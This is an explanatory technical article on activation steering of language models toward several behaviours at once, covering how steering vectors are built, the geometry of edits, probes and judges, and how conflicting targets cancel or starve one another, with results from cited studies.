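# Steering a language model toward several targets at once: conflicts between activation-steering objectives and ways to reconcile them

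## How activation steering works

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while the model runs by editing its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on its way to each word. It leaves the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, unchanged, whereas fine-tuning, the usual alternative, retrains the model and changes them. Researchers have used steering to make models more truthful or less toxic, and to make them refuse requests more often or less often. Most of this work steers one behaviour at a time, but people who deploy a model usually want several things from it at once, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. An edit that serves one of these targets can weaken or reverse the effect of an edit that serves another.

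### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Each vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to the vector, and a small neural network processes the result and adds its output. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

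An activation, written h, is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta used in much steering research, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each, so a text of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations. Because each layer works on the output of the previous one, changing h at a middle layer alters what all later layers compute, and attention carries the change to later tokens.

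### Making and adding a steering vector

To steer toward a behaviour, one needs a direction in this space of activations that corresponds to it. The standard recipe comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They took multiple-choice questions with two answers, one showing the target behaviour and one showing its opposite. They ran the model on each question twice, once with each answer letter appended, recorded the activation at that letter, and subtracted one activation from the other. The average over hundreds of such pairs is the steering vector:

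v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Here hᵢ⁺ is the activation for the answer that shows the behaviour in pair i, hᵢ⁻ is the activation for the opposite answer, and N is the number of pairs. The subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share, such as the topic and the wording of the question.

Pairs can also use formats other than multiple choice. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses short dialogues to capture sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In one, a self-described geography professor says that Bishkek is in Germany and asks the model where it is. The model agrees in the sycophantic reply and says the city is in Kyrgyzstan in the candid one.

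*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) argues for using the average difference between paired "positive" and "negative" activations as the steering vector. Of all the constant vectors that could be added to the negative activations, this one brings them closest to their positive partners in average squared distance, for the same reason that the mean is the number closest in squared error to a list of numbers. In Im and Li's multiple-choice tests, the mean difference beat vectors from a trained classifier and from principal component analysis (which finds the direction of greatest variation) on all seven behaviours. But squared distance between activations is only a stand-in for behaviour, and when the model wrote freely, the classifier's vector had a larger effect than the mean difference on three of the seven.

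They also found that on questions where the unsteered model already favoured the target answer, adding the mean-difference vector lowered that answer's average probability for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points. The method fits the vector to activations that need to change and has no safeguard for those that don't.

Once we have v, the edit itself is one line:

h' = h + a·v

The number a is the strength of the edit. A positive strength makes the behaviour more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Panickssery and colleagues applied the edit to every token after the user's prompt. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 with the sycophancy vector at strength 2 replied that this was a great idea. At strength −2, it declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar and fat.

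Researchers also have to choose which layer to steer, usually by trying them all. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, scanned four models and found that the best layers are close together within a model but differ between models: layers 12 to 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, and 17 to 19 of 28 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. Steering strengths are even harder to compare across papers, because the same number can mean different things. Bajwa and Poesio scale their vectors so that a strength of 1 moves the average activation without the behaviour exactly to the average activation with it. Raj instead reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical length of an activation at that layer.

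### The geometry of an edit

A real activation has thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show what the edits do. In this example, h is the arrow from the origin to (3, 4), and v is the arrow from the origin to (1, 0), which points east and has length 1.

- **Dot product.** Multiply matching coordinates and add: 3×1 + 4×0 = 3. The result is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions.
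- **Cosine.** Divide the dot product by the two lengths. Here h has length 5, so the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. It measures agreement in direction alone, from 1 down to −1.
- **Projection.** Split h into a part along v, which is (3, 0), and a perpendicular part, which is (0, 4), and keep one of them.

Adding v at strength 2 takes h to (5, 4). The arrow now points further east, with a cosine of about 0.78, and its length has grown from 5 to about 6.4. Addition always mixes the change in direction with the change in length, and how much of each we get depends on the starting position of h.

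Another edit removes the direction by subtracting the part of h that lies along v. When v has length 1, the result is h' = h − (h·v)v, so with v = (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). This edit has no strength to tune, and it makes an activation neutral whether it pointed strongly toward the behaviour or strongly away from it.

Rotation turns h toward v and keeps its length. Turning (3, 4) to (4, 3) raises its cosine with v to 0.8 and leaves the length at 5. Vu and Nguyen (2025) show in *Angular Steering* that addition and removal are both special cases of rotation if the length is held fixed. Addition can turn an activation by any angle under 180 degrees, and removal always leaves it at 90 degrees to v. They argue that direction matters more than length, partly because current models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 rescale each activation to a standard size before every attention and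 feed-forward layer, which discards much of the information in its length.

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, compared the roles of an activation's direction and length on seven models and four datasets covering truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Classifiers given only the direction did about as well as classifiers given the whole activation, while those given only the length did little better than chance. Most of the information about the behaviour is therefore in the direction. But length still affected the quality of the text. When they rotated activations far toward the target, the models predicted ordinary text better if the length was allowed to grow by a fifth than if it was held fixed, as in strict rotation.

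The last idea we need is the gradient. Suppose every point in the plane has a score, say the product of its two coordinates, so that (3, 4) scores 12. The gradient at a point is the vector that points in the direction of steepest increase, and at (3, 4) it is (4, 3). The dot product of the gradient with any small step predicts how much the score will change. For example, adding 0.1 to the first coordinate gives a predicted change of 0.1×4 = 0.4, and (3.1, 4) does score 12.4. A small step perpendicular to the gradient leaves the score almost unchanged, and a small step with a negative dot product lowers it. Training takes the gradient of an error with respect to the model's weights and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction to reduce the error. We can also take the gradient of a score with respect to an activation, so ideas from training might carry over to steering.

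### Probes and judges

Researchers check the effect of steering in two places, inside the model and in the text it writes.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and outputs how likely it is that some behaviour or attribute is present. The simplest kind computes the dot product of the activation vector h with a fixed vector of weights and compares the result with a threshold. Probes need little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear probe as a way to see what each layer of a network contributes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research behind the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of its Gemini model to catch misuse.

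A probe's weights also form a direction that can be used for steering. Bajwa and Poesio tried this on Llama 3.1 8B. For deception, and for awareness that a situation is high-stakes, the probe's direction was better at detecting the behaviour and the mean difference was better at producing it. For sycophancy, the pattern reversed. A direction that detects a behaviour well may therefore be poor for steering, and a higher probe score after steering does not show that the text has changed.

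To score the text itself, most studies use a judge, which is a second language model that receives the question, the steered answer and a definition of the behaviour, and returns a score. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, includes a prompt for the judge to rate from 0 to 2 how clearly a text contains a concept, disregarding grammar and logical coherence. A garbled text can still earn points on that scale, so coherence needs its own score. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to score both the behaviour, from 0 to 10, and coherence, from 0 to 100. A coherence score of 0 means broken text, 50 means partly understandable but confused text, and 100 means a grammatical, consistent answer to the question. The judge is instructed in the calibration prompt not to consider whether the answer is true, so a fluent falsehood can score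 100 for coherence.

Ghasemi and colleagues had a judge model from a different company re-score one full set of results, and the two judges' scores correlated at 0.78 for behaviour and 0.86 for coherence. That is good enough to rank methods that differ clearly, but it is weaker evidence when the differences are small. It also doesn't show whether the judges agree with people, which Raj, who used GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, lists as untested.

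The paired scores show that steering too hard typically lowers both the behaviour score and coherence. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. The behaviour score peaked at a low or moderate strength and then fell, while coherence fell throughout. When two vectors are added at once, coherence can drop abruptly. In Qwen2.5 7B, Ghasemi and colleagues measured average coherence of 90 at half their reference strength, 46 at full strength and 6 at double.

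Steering can damage a model in ways that a coherence score doesn't measure. Raj chose strengths that should lower a model's score by no more than three percentage points on any of three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The same strengths lowered accuracy by about 10 points on average on school mathematics problems, which had not been used to choose them, although most of the individual drops were within the margin of error. In free text, steering against sycophancy reduced it and steering toward it increased it, as intended, but steering in either direction along the hallucination vector slightly increased hallucination.

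### Two targets, one answer

All of this concerns a single vector. To steer toward several targets, the obvious extension is plain addition, which gives each target its own vector and its own fixed strength and adds them all:

h' = h + a₁·v₁ + a₂·v₂ + …

*Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the MAT-Steer method, illustrates how steering targets can conflict with the prompt "How has immigration harmed the job market?" A model steered only toward helpfulness may accept the question's assumption that immigration has done harm and list harms, while one steered only away from bias may say it can't answer. When the researchers steered a Qwen2.5 model toward both targets with the same edit at every token, helpfulness dominated and the answer became more biased.

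This single prompt illustrates the problem, but we can't tell from it how common the problem is. The two targets can both be met here, because a good answer can discuss what is known about immigration and jobs while pointing out that the question presumes harm. The difficulty is finding an edit that makes the model produce such an answer.

A choice of steering vectors and strengths is Pareto-optimal if no other available choice improves one target without worsening another. The results of all Pareto-optimal choices form the Pareto front, the set of best trade-offs that a method can reach.

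Multitask training, in which one model learns several tasks together, has a similar problem. Each task has its own gradient, and a step that improves the model on one task can make it worse on another. Researchers have developed rules for combining conflicting gradients. Those rules govern weight updates over many training steps, whereas steering changes activations while the model generates a single answer. Can they also settle cases like the immigration question at inference time?

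## What counts as a conflict between targets

Two targets conflict most directly when steering toward one makes the text worse on the other, as when steering toward helpfulness made the answer about immigration more biased. Researchers also use "conflict" to describe the angle between two steering vectors or between two gradients. Both angles are easy to compute without generating any text, but they are weak predictors of how steering will change it.

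### Three senses of conflict

Call the targets A and B, and their steering vectors v_A and v_B.

The targets have **opposed vectors** if the cosine of v_A and v_B is negative. Researchers usually compute each vector once per layer, so the cosine is the same for every prompt.

Some targets have a score computed from the activation, such as a probe's output. Two such targets, A and B, have a **gradient conflict** if the gradients of their scores, g_A and g_B, have a negative dot product at the current activation h. A small step along g_A then lowers B's score, and a small step along g_B lowers A's. Because gradients generally change with h, two targets can have a gradient conflict at one token but not at the next.

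Two targets, A and B, have a **behavioural conflict** if the steered text does better on A and worse on B than the unsteered text. Detecting this requires generating text and judging it. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) show a judge a steered and an unsteered answer to the same question and ask which puts more emphasis on a given value. They define spillover as how often the steered answer wins on values that the steering did not target. At 50%, those values did not change. Above 50%, they rose along with the target, and below 50%, they fell.

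For a small edit, one formula connects the vectors and gradients to the outcome. Adding v_A at strength a changes B's score by approximately

a·(g_B · v_A)

The dot product g_B · v_A combines target A's vector with target B's gradient. It uses neither the cosine of the two vectors nor the dot product of the two gradients. It isn't symmetric, since g_B · v_A can be positive while g_A · v_B is negative.

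Two behaviours often affect each other in opposite directions. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models toward about 50 behaviours each and had a judge score every answer on 67 behaviours. Among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two vectors and the dot product of two gradients are the same in either order, so neither can correctly predict the signs of both effects in such a pair.

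### Each kind of conflict on its own

Take an activation with three coordinates, (x, y, z), that starts at (0, 0, 0).

For a behavioural conflict alone, let A's score be x and B's score be y − x². At the starting point the gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which are perpendicular, and we can use the same two arrows as steering vectors. Adding both at strength 0.1 raises A by 0.1 and B by 0.09. Adding both at strength 2 raises A by 2 and *lowers* B by 2. Nothing was wrong with the directions; the step was too long for a local measurement to describe. (One target can also lose simply because the other's vector is much longer.)

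Two targets can have a gradient conflict and no other kind. Let A's score be x and B's be y − x/2. The gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (−1/2, 1, 0), with a dot product of −1/2. Let the steering vectors be v_A = (1, 1, 0) and v_B = (0, 1, 0), which have a cosine of about 0.71. Adding both at strength 1 takes the activation to (1, 2, 0), which raises A's score by 1 and B's by 1.5. A gradient conflict means only that a small step along one target's gradient lowers the other's score. Some other small step improves both scores unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero. Gradient conflict is also a poor predictor of final results in multitask training.

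Two steering vectors can point in opposing directions without their targets conflicting, because the cosine between them can depend on a coordinate that affects neither target. Suppose A's score is x and B's is y, so neither depends on z. The vectors (1, 0, 0) for A and (0, 1, 0) for B have a cosine of 0. If we change them to (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, −2), their dot product is −4 and each has length √5, so the cosine is −0.8. Adding both vectors still raises each score by 1. If the third coordinate is +2 in both vectors instead, the cosine is +0.8, and each score again rises by 1.

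### Many vectors for one behaviour

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that most of a real activation space resembles that third coordinate. For a small edit, the change in the model's scores for the next token is about a·Jv, where the Jacobian J is a matrix of how fast each score changes with each coordinate of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves the effect unchanged. Steering vectors are then non-identifiable, meaning that no observation of the output can single out one of them as the true direction for a behaviour.

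They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with five traits, including formality, politeness and sentiment. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed the text's trait scores by 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations on average, below the conventional 0.2 threshold for a negligible effect. They also compared each trait's mean-difference vector with a vector from principal component analysis. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores differed little. For sentiment in Llama, where the cosine was −0.54, the scores differed by 0.19 standard deviations. This is the closest example in a real model of opposed vectors without a behavioural conflict, although both vectors serve the same target. The test also compares one steered text with another, so two vectors that both had very little effect would pass.

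Venkatesh and Kurapath put the invisible share of directions at 86 to 94%. That number deserves less weight than the argument behind it. It comes from counting the directions in which activations hardly varied over 200 prompts, and a direction in which activations rarely vary isn't necessarily one that the output ignores. The paper acknowledges this gap. With one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can reveal variation in at most 199 directions out of the 2,048 or 4,096 that the paper lists, so a share above 90% was guaranteed before anyone ran the model. (The paper's own formula, applied to its own counts, gives 93 to 99%.)

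Their measurements of the raw next-token scores support a more modest reading. When the added perpendicular vector was as long as the steering vector, it moved those scores 54 to 84% as far as the steering vector did in Llama, and 85 to 105% as far in Qwen. The perpendicular vector therefore barely changed the classifiers' trait scores, but it clearly changed the output as a whole. This still matters for conflicts between targets, because many vectors produce about the same amount of formality but may differ in what else they change and in their angle to the vector for another target.

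*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) also supports this weaker claim. It compares vectors trained with seven types of prompt for the same behaviours in Llama 2 7B. The vectors pointed in distinctly different directions but performed about equally well.

### How well angles predict side effects

Pan and colleagues show how much the angle between two targets can depend on how their directions are computed. They studied four values in climate policy debates: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and obligations to future generations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the steering vectors for these values had cosines of 0.70 to 0.85 with one another. Linear probes for the same values, trained on the same questions, had cosines below 0.20. A linear probe's weights are the gradient of its score before any threshold, so the gradients were close to perpendicular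 even though the steering vectors pointed in similar directions. The probes were also almost perpendicular to the steering vectors, with cosines of 0.01 to 0.09.

If the angles between steering vectors determined behaviour, adding vectors this close together should raise all four values at once. On the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, where the vectors were even more entangled by Pan and colleagues' measure, plain addition made the requested value win 55.2% of comparisons and the other values 49.4%. The requested value therefore rose only slightly, and the others stayed at about chance, though Pan and colleagues describe the result as substantial spillover because the two figures are close.

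In larger surveys of behaviours, the cosine between two steering vectors is only weakly related to the effect of one on the other's behaviour. Raj steered four models toward each of seven behaviours and measured the effect on the other six, at seven depths, always with an added vector a fifth as long as a typical activation. Across the 1,176 measurements, the rank correlation between cosine and effect was 0.29. The correlation between their absolute values was 0.04. In Ong and colleagues' data, the raw cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refined versions explained 23%. They also found no positive correlation between a steering vector's cosine with the vector for refusing requests and its measured effect on refusal, although a common safety heuristic treats a steering vector as harmless if that cosine is low.

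Ong and colleagues then tried a forecast that resembles g_B · v_A. They used ordinary text to estimate how a change at the steered layer affects a later layer, applied that estimate to A's vector, and took the dot product of the result with a probe for B. For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, this method got the sign right in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It also predicted the overall pattern of side effects better than the raw cosine did on all three models, but its rank correlations were still low (0.27 to 0.39).

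Cosines are hard to interpret partly because no fixed value shows that two vectors are unrelated. Two random vectors in a space of d dimensions have an average cosine of 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d, a baseline used in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026). With 4,096 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.016, so a cosine of −0.05 is well outside the range expected by chance, even though the two vectors are almost perpendicular. Unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular by default, so near-perpendicularity is poor evidence that a model has separated two concepts. Anything that two vectors share also raises their cosine, and *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that one dominant direction does this even between representations of unrelated things.

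Cosines also depend on the scale of each coordinate, as *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but multiplying the first coordinate by 3 turns them into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. If the next layer divides its weights for that coordinate by 3, a simple network still computes the same output. Dot products between gradients also change under this kind of rescaling. The product g_B · v_A stays the same, because the rescaling that triples a coordinate of the vector v_A divides the same coordinate of the gradient g_B by 3.

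### Human values on a circle

The angles between steering vectors do carry some information, most clearly when researchers compare many pairs at once. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged basic human values on a circle. Neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), tend to be compatible, while opposite values, such as self-direction and conformity, tend to compete. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) asked whether steering vectors for these values have the same layout.

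They assembled about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that expresses a particular value and one neutral answer. They built vectors for 20 values from 200 of these answer pairs per value, using seven steering methods. With 20 values spaced evenly on a circle, neighbours are 18 degrees apart, so the theory predicts a cosine of 0.95 for neighbours and −1 for opposites. They subtracted the average of all 20 vectors from each one, computed the cosines for all 190 pairs of vectors, and compared their ranking with the predicted ranking.

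On the base version of Qwen3.5 9B (the model before any training to follow instructions), mean-difference vectors had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the theory, compared with 0.51 for the best method and 0.22 for the model's unsteered activations. The correlation for mean-difference vectors was about the same with fresh examples and with paraphrased ones. It fell to 0.24 on the instruction-tuned version, which is closer to what people deploy.

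Three of the seven methods train a vector directly to make the model choose the desired answer, without using where the activations lie. Their vectors showed no significant match with the circle. On Qwen, they still made the model choose the desired answer 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points more often, compared with 9.4 to 11.7 points for the other four methods. On Llama 3.1 8B, they were well behind the best methods. The Qwen result is another example of non-identifiability, because a vector can steer the model toward one value even if its angles to the vectors for other values aren't meaningful.

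Abootorabi and colleagues also measured behaviour by steering toward each value in turn and recording how often the model then chose answers that expressed each of the other 19, which gives 380 ordered pairs. Some values are easier to shift than others, and some vectors have strong effects on all values, so they subtracted the average for each steered value and each measured value. The remaining effect should fall steadily with distance around the circle. On a scale where 1 is a perfectly steady fall, the four methods that build on activations scored 0.33 to 0.83 on Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 on Llama. The three methods that train on the output scored 0.08 to 0.20 on Qwen and below zero on Llama.

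So with the right method, angles help to *rank* pairs of values by how well they go together, but the study doesn't establish that a negative cosine marks a conflict. Subtracting the average from 20 vectors makes them sum to zero, so some of their cosines must be negative even if all the original vectors pointed roughly the same way. Similarly, a value with a negative transfer figure gained less than the averages would suggest, but it may still have gained. The behavioural test used multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show what happens in free text.

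*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of emotions in a speech model, suggests a better way to judge whether two targets are distinct, which is to compare their similarity with how closely two separately built vectors for the same target match. The study built each emotion's vector twice, from separate groups of speakers. The two vectors for "happy" had a cosine of 0.60 with each other, and "happy" had a cosine of 0.59 with "surprise", so the two emotions were barely distinguishable in the data. The two vectors for "sad" were closer to each other than to those for any other emotion, by a margin of 0.58. These margins separated the emotions that steering could produce from those it could not. About a third of the apparent similarity between emotions came from using the same speakers for both.

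### Conflicts in the values and conflicts in the method

Suppose the generated text really has gained on A and lost on B. Either no answer to that prompt could have done well on both targets, or such an answer exists and the edit didn't produce it.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, set out to create conflicts between the values themselves. They took 12 pairs of values from opposite sides of Schwartz's circle and wrote scenarios that set one against the other. In one, a government proposes total surveillance of data to prevent terrorism, so security conflicts with self-direction. Some versions require a binding choice between two options under time pressure. No edit to the activations can produce an answer that both adopts the surveillance programme and rejects it.

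Steering can still make a model favor one side. When Zhang and colleagues prompted ten models to argue for a value, answer neutrally or argue against it, the models' support for the value fell in that order in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. The priority between two such values is therefore easy to change, but somebody has to decide what it should be, because a method for combining vectors can't.

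The same two values need not conflict under a different prompt. A model asked to *discuss* the surveillance proposal can present both the case for security and the case for privacy well. Whether a conflict is real depends on the combination of targets, question and form of the answer. Length is a common source of conflict. For example, a request for a deep explanation in one sentence is at least partly a real conflict. Ong and colleagues found that a single pattern, mostly a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the side effects they measured.

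Their example of thoroughness and uncertainty seems different. A thorough answer can include where the evidence is thin, so if steering toward candour about uncertainty makes answers less thorough, the edit is at fault. The same is true of the immigration question.

One can tell the two apart by searching, without steering, for an answer that meets both targets. This can mean prompting the unsteered model for both qualities, sampling many answers, or writing one by hand, and then having the same judge score the results on both targets. If one answer does well on both, the steering method caused the conflict and a better method could remove it. If none does, the cause is less certain, because a suitable answer may exist that nobody has found.

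## When one target is starved

A requested target is starved if it stays the same or gets worse while another target improves. This can happen even when a good answer could meet both. Simply adding the targets' steering vectors together can starve a target whose own vector works well alone.

### How a sum reverses one of its parts

Take two steering directions of length 1, u₁ and u₂, with a cosine of −0.45. Add them with strengths 2.8 and 1:

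s = 2.8·u₁ + 1·u₂

The dot product of s with each direction gives the distance the edit moves an activation along that direction. Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.45 with the other, so

s·u₁ = 2.8 − 0.45×1 = 2.35

s·u₂ = 1 − 0.45×2.8 = −0.26

The first target keeps most of its 2.8 units, but the activation ends up 0.26 units further from the second target. The second vector moves it 1 unit closer, while the first vector moves it 1.26 units away.

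For any strengths a₁ and a₂ and any negative cosine c, the movement along u₂ is a₂ − a₁·|c|. This is below zero when

a₁/a₂ > 1/|c|

The second target reverses once the first strength exceeds 1/|c| times the second, where c is the negative cosine between their steering vectors. This threshold is about 2.2 at a cosine of −0.45, 10 at −0.1, and 1.25 at −0.8. It is never less than 1, so neither of two targets reverses when their strengths are equal. With three targets at equal strength, one can still reverse. For example, a target with a cosine of −0.6 to each of the other two moves by 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2.

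The strengths in this condition depend on the lengths of the vectors as well as their multipliers. If one raw steering vector is 2.8 times as long as another and both get the same multiplier, the ratio of their strengths is 2.8, although nobody chose to favour the first target.

Both numbers in the example were measured, but on different sets of behaviours, and I combined them only for illustration. Ghasemi and colleagues found the cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone at layer 14 of Llama 3.2 3B. The ratio of 2.8 is between the lengths of the longest and shortest vectors for a set of personality traits at layer 7 of the same model. At layer 14, it was only 1.4. With that ratio and the same cosine, the second target would still gain, but by 0.37 instead of 1.

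Cosines between steering vectors only weakly predict side effects in the generated text, but the same condition can be stated using measured effects on behaviour. The second target is starved when the first vector's side effect on it outweighs the second vector's intended effect.

### Other routes to starvation

Cancellation weakens targets without reversing them. When two directions with a cosine of −0.45 are both added at strength 1, the activation moves only 0.55 along each. If one of the behaviours needs a larger push than that before the text changes, steering toward it has no visible effect.

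Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* that a vector learned from unsteered activations may also stop pointing toward its target once a vector at an earlier layer has shifted those activations. They steered the Big Five personality traits, each at its own layer. When they steered Llama 3 8B toward high extraversion, low agreeableness and high neuroticism together, separately trained vectors made the text incoherent before the traits changed much. Training each vector on activations that the earlier vectors had already shifted produced stronger traits for the same loss of fluency. This result fits their explanation, though their tests used answers of at most 20 tokens.

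Some behaviours are hard to steer, even when they are the only target. Ghasemi and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.2 3B both more empathetic and more sycophantic with six simple combinations of rotations. Empathy rose by up to 0.8 points on a 10-point scale, while sycophancy stayed within 0.1 of its unsteered score of 1.9. Their own method, ORBIT, raised sycophancy to 3.4, so it can be steered.

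Coherence limits the total steering strength. Hoppe and colleagues reject any strength that raises perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the text, by 50% or more. Ghasemi and colleagues search for the largest strength that keeps the text coherent, separately for each combination of targets. Under such a limit, the targets must divide a limited total strength. The sum of K perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length √K, so if the whole edit may have length L, each target gets L/√K. With four targets, each gets half of what it would get alone. Behaviours that respond only to strong steering are then the first to disappear.

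The limit can also rule out the layer where steering is most effective. When plain addition was used to steer Llama 3.1 8B toward humour and sycophancy together, it scored highest at layer 16, with 6.1 out of 10, but coherence fell to 50 out of 100 and most of the text was gibberish.

### Measures that reveal a starved target

The mean score over all targets can rise while the score for one target falls. Ghasemi and colleagues report three measures of balance across targets. Let Δₖ be the steered score minus the unsteered score for target k, and let K be the number of targets.

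- **Smallest gain** is the lowest of the Δₖ. It is negative if any target got worse.
- **Fraction of targets improved** is the share of targets with Δₖ above zero. An unchanged score counts as a failure.
- **Geometric gain** is the K-th root of the product of the absolute values |Δₖ|. It has a plus sign if every target improved and a minus sign otherwise. (The published formula also adds a tiny constant to each |Δₖ| to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.)

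Suppose three targets change by +3, +1 and −0.5. The mean gain is positive, at 1.17, but the smallest gain is −0.5. Two thirds of the targets improved, and the geometric gain, which is the cube root of the product of the three changes, is −1.14.

A positive geometric gain favors balance, because one small gain lowers the whole product. A negative one is harder to interpret, because a more negative value doesn't necessarily mean a worse result. Changes of +8, +8 and −1 give −4, while three losses of 1 give only −1. The smallest gain better shows how much the worst-off target lost.

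Ghasemi and colleagues applied these measures to plain addition on two benchmarks. ToneBank has 1,184 questions that a model can answer in an expert, empathetic, cautious, casual or concise tone. TraitFactory, which they built, has 1,077 prompts, and they steered toward five of its traits: deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy. They tested every combination of one, two or three targets. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B:

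| Benchmark | Targets | Mean score, unsteered to steered | Smallest gain | Targets improved | Geometric gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToneBank | 1 | 3.80 to 5.75 | +2.45 | 95% | +2.52 |
| ToneBank | 2 | 5.06 to 5.72 | −0.08 | 49% | +0.44 |
| ToneBank | 3 | 5.22 to 5.49 | −0.99 | 35% | −0.13 |
| TraitFactory | 1 | 1.43 to 2.69 | +1.20 | 93% | +2.30 |
| TraitFactory | 2 | 1.76 to 2.50 | +0.41 | 42% | +0.49 |
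| TraitFactory | 3 | 1.92 to 2.33 | −0.14 | 29% | +0.11 |

With three tones, the mean score rose from 5.22 to 5.49 even though only about a third of the requested tones improved. The worst-off tone lost almost a full point, and the geometric gain was negative. The same thing happened on the two larger models. The mean rose from 5.21 to 5.62 on Qwen2.5 7B, with a geometric gain of −0.02, and from 5.16 to 5.74 on Llama 3.1 8B, with a geometric gain of −0.07.

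On TraitFactory with three traits, the geometric gain is positive although the smallest gain is negative. This can't happen for a single set of changes, so the table's figures must be averages over many cases. A positive average doesn't mean that every target improved in every case.

The exact values also need some caution. With one target, the rise in the mean, the smallest gain and the geometric gain should be the same number, but for ToneBank they are 1.95, 2.45 and 2.52. The unsteered scores should not depend on the number of targets, since every tone appears in the same number of combinations, but they rise from 3.80 to 5.22. The judge may score differently when it rates several tones at once, or the tests may have used different samples of questions. The decline in balance from one target to three is too large for these discrepancies to explain, but small differences between rows are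 not meaningful.

### Two writing preferences at once

Tones such as concise and expert conflict somewhat. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested targets that should be easier to combine in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*. They took 36 writing preferences from PLUME, a benchmark of imaginary users who each want emails or summaries written in a particular way. One user wants news summaries with a step-by-step structure, similes, ampersands and the style of a children's book, and a single text can have all four.

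They built a mean-difference vector for each preference in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tuned its layer and strength separately. A judge scored how strongly the text expressed the trait, from 0 to 100. They kept the setting with the highest trait score among those with an average coherence of at least 75.

Steering barely affected some traits, even when each was the only target. It worked well in both models for bullet points, rhetorical questions and a formal or informal tone. Rhyme, screenplay format and conditional expressions were among the worst in both. Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for traits that are common in a model's ordinary output and affect the whole text, whereas rhyme matters mostly at the ends of lines. Many vectors were built from short questions and lost much of their effect on emails and summaries, so a target can fail in a new setting even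 without a second vector.

They then applied two vectors at once in five ways:

- **Orthogonalised:** remove from the second vector its part along the first, then add both at their tuned strengths.
- **Different layers:** apply each vector at its own best layer, or one layer apart if they share it.
- **Tuned mean:** multiply each vector by its tuned strength and take the average.
- **Unit norm, at layer 16 or at layer 20:** scale both vectors to length 1, average them and multiply by one shared strength.

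The table gives average scores for the two traits, the number of points lost compared with steering for one trait, and coherence.

| Method | Qwen: traits 1 and 2 | Points lost | Coherence | Llama: traits 1 and 2 | Points lost | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 45.2, 48.3 | 28.5 | 36.8 | 63.9, 49.0 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 51.3, 48.5 | 26.6 | 40.5 | 55.2, 50.7 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
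| Tuned mean | 43.2, 47.6 | 29.9 | 47.9 | 61.9, 42.8 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
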